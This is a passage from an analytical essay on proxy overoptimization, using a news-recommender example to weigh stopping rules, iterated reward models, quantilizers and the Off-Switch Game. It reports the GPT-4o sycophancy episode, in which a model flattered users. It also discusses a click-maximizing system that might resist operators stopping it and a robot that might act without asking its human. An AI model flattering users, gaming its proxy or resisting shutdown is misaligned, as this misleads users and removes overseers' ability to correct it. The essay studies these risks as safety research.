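| 1 | √x + √y | Local news | 35, 35, 30 | 17.309 |
| 2 | √y + √z | Clickable articles | 35, 32.5, 32.5 | 17.318 |
| 3 | √x + √z | Diverse articles | 33.75, 32.5, 33.75 | 17.320 |

At the start, clickable articles have a sensitivity of 0.158, local news 0.091 and diverse articles 0.065, so the designer pairs clickable articles with diverse ones. After the first round, local news is the scarcest and therefore the most sensitive. The designer can pair it with either of the other two, which are tied for least sensitive. The process converges to 33⅓ articles of each kind, where fractions of an article stand for averages over several days.

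In the proof, true utility never falls, so it must converge. It can't converge at a state where two attributes have different sensitivities, because a proxy built from those two attributes would raise it further. When U is concave and C is convex, a state with equal sensitivities and no slack is optimal.

Because each proxy matches true utility in every state the recommender can reach, the recommender can optimize at any speed without passing a turning point. Pairing the wrong attributes also does fairly little harm. If the designer had started with diverse articles and local news, the feed would have moved to 10, 45 and 45, and true utility would still have risen to 16.58. Serious harm requires a proxy that weighs its two attributes wrongly, or a recommender that uses up the attribute it was supposed to leave alone.

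### If we could measure all that

Neth objects that people use proxies because they lack the measurements these remedies require. The proxy may need to include any attribute at some point, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. Finding sensitivities requires measuring true utility, and holding the other attributes constant requires observing them. If we can measure every attribute, he writes, "it's not clear why we should use proxies at all".

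The objection is strong, but measuring something occasionally can be much easier than including it in an objective. A recommender has to score every article it considers, perhaps millions a day, while a designer who revises the proxy once a month could survey a few thousand readers each time. The method is therefore realistic when an attribute is hard to measure, but it doesn't help with attributes that nobody can measure or has thought of.

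Neth also objects that Proposition 5 assumes compactness, which excludes utilities that are bounded below. This objection matters less. The utility of the three-way feed never falls below zero, but the rounds still converge because the feasible feeds form a bounded region that contains a best feed.

Developers of language models already rebuild their proxies between rounds of training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter model. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared pairs of the latest model's responses, and the researchers trained a new proxy on these comparisons. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the model had moved far from its starting point. With the fourth round's proxies, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances when training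 restarted from the original model.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every design. The best results came from keeping all the earlier judgments and restarting from the original model each time. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A better proxy doesn't necessarily repair the damage an earlier one caused, which is a reason to stop early even if a replacement is planned.

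These results support rebuilding the proxy, but they don't resolve Neth's objection, because the gold model defined true utility in the experiment and the researchers could query it at any time.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and optimize it until true utility starts to fall. They then stop, try to build a better proxy, and repeat. They don't have to measure each attribute or calculate sensitivities, as long as they have a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse.

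With immediate and accurate feedback, the rule stops the recommender in the running example at x = 51, where true utility is only 0.0007 below its maximum. But the rule doesn't guarantee an overall gain, because true utility may fall from the first swap. It also doesn't guarantee that the designer will find a better proxy.

Delayed effects are a more serious problem. Suppose the recommender makes one swap a day and readers' opinions reflect the feed as it was some time ago:

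| Delay in readers' opinions | Clickable articles when the decline appears | True utility at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 14.14 |
| 15 days | 65 | 13.98 |
| 30 days | 80 | 13.42 |
| 40 days | 90 | 12.65 |

With a delay of 30 days, the designer learns of the decline only when the entire gain is lost. Slowing the recommender to one swap every ten days would reduce the overshoot from 30 swaps to three, with a loss of less than 0.01. This is a practical reason for the speed limit in Proposition 4, although the designer has to know roughly how long the delay is.

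True utility can also change for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. If a run of depressing news lowered readers' satisfaction by 0.1 a day, the designer would see a decline on the first day and stop a recommender that was helping. If something else raised satisfaction by 0.1 a day, total satisfaction would keep rising until about x = 89. By then, the recommender itself would have lowered satisfaction by about 0.67.

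The designer of a news app can separate these effects by leaving some readers on the old feed and comparing the two groups. That is harder when an optimizer changes something everyone shares. If the recommender's choices drove publishers of diverse articles out of business, readers on the old feed would lose those articles too.

A comparison also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

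Before the launch, most of OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, completing the rollout on April 25, 2025. Two days later the problem was clear, and on April 28 OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

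This is close to Neth's rule in practice, including the attempt to build a better proxy, which OpenAI made by adding sycophancy to its launch evaluations. The testers' general sense that something was wrong was more reliable than the measurements, as the rule requires, but OpenAI didn't act on it until the update had reached the public. The episode shows that a developer can reverse a bad update within days. It isn't evidence of diminishing marginal utility, because OpenAI didn't report how quality changed during training.

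### Systems that would lose by stopping

Stopping also requires a system that does not resist being stopped. A recommender that stops at the turning point gets 50 clicks instead of 100. If it could plan ahead and influence its operators, a fixed goal of maximizing clicks would give it a reason to keep them from stopping it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell briefly mention that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to change the proxy.

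One proposed solution is to make the system uncertain about what people want. In the Off-Switch Game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide. If the person always judges correctly, the robot never does worse on average by letting them decide.

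Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that this result depends on strong assumptions. In his example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice accepts 90% of the time, with an average utility of 45, and otherwise declines and gets zero, so asking is worth 40.5.

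The advantage of asking is only 0.5, so a small chance of misunderstanding can remove it. If Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e. Once e exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth adds that a system might not value the information, for example if it gives extra weight to the risk of being misled or doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly.

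The news app's recommender is a simpler case because its objective is a fixed count of clicks, so it has no uncertainty about readers' wishes that it could resolve by asking. Neth still thinks it is arguably easier to build systems that accept being switched off than to build the best proxy for every state. That seems right, since a designer needs only one reliable way to stop a system but would need a new proxy whenever the sensitivities changed.

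### Stopping without watching true utility

Karwowski and colleagues give a rule that doesn't require measuring true reward during optimization. Instead, the designer supplies an angle θ, an upper limit on how far the direction of true reward can differ from the direction of the proxy. The rule builds on their geometric account of reinforcement learning, in which true reward can start to fall when the optimizer's path bends at a boundary.

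Let φ be the angle between the optimizer's next step and the proxy's direction. For each unit of distance, the proxy rises by its own length, ‖R‖, multiplied by cos φ. In the worst case, the angle between the step and the true reward's direction is φ + θ, and true reward falls if this exceeds 90°. That is the same as saying that cos φ is less than sin θ, so the designer should stop as soon as

gain in proxy reward per unit of distance < sin θ × ‖R‖

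(The pseudocode printed with the rule has the inequality the wrong way round, but the formal statement is correct.)

Consider again the feed in which clickable, diverse and dull articles score 1, 0.8 and 0 on the proxy but are really worth 0.8, 1 and 0. The true angle between the two rewards is about 22°. While there are dull articles to replace, the proxy gains 0.75 per unit of distance. When they run out, this drops to 0.14. The result depends on the limit that the designer chose:

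| Limit on the angle (θ) | Stop when the gain is below | Final feed | True value | True value if the proxy was exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.07 | All clickable | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 22° | 0.28 | 56% clickable, 44% diverse | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The recommender stops at the turning point, before true value falls, if the limit is set correctly. If the limit is too small, the recommender pushes the proxy as far as it can, as if there were no rule. But if the proxy were exactly right, the cautious designer would give up 0.09 of a possible gain of 0.40.

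The rule stops the optimizer as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy would fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the rule picks the stopping point with the best worst case. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, it prevented every fall in true reward, but the average reward lost by stopping early ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. They recommend the method mainly when avoiding overoptimization is essential.

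The designer still needs some information about the true reward to choose θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a limited number of expert judgments, or from the amount of data used to train a learned reward. They also suggest using the stopping point as a signal to collect more information and refine the proxy, which would make the rule a more precise version of chill optimization.

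This rule would not have stopped the recommender in the running example. A full feed with two attributes can move only toward more clicks or more diversity, and each swap toward clicks gains exactly one click from start to finish. The angle between the directions that increase the proxy and true utility is 0° before x = 50 and 180° afterwards. When marginal utility diminishes, the direction that increases true utility changes as attributes become scarce, so a limit on the angle that is correct at the start may be wrong later.

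### Limiting how hard the system optimizes

Cross and colleagues argue for designs that limit optimization pressure, instead of relying only on training a system to have the right values before deployment. Their example is the *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of possible actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the recommender generates many ordinary feeds by drawing articles from a pool in which one in five is clickable, then picks at random from the tenth of feeds with the most clickable articles. The chosen feed contains about 27 clickable articles on average, and readers' true utility rises from 13.42 to about 13.74. Picking from the top thousandth instead gives about 34 clickable articles and a true utility of about 13.96. Neither comes near the turning point, because ordinary feeds with 50 clickable articles are extremely rare.

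The designer has to know that ordinary feeds are safe, but not where the turning point is. The protection also limits the benefit when the proxy is good. For readers with the linear utility 0.6x + 0.4y, the best feed is all clickable and has a true utility of 60, but picking from the top tenth would raise true utility only from 44 to about 45.4.
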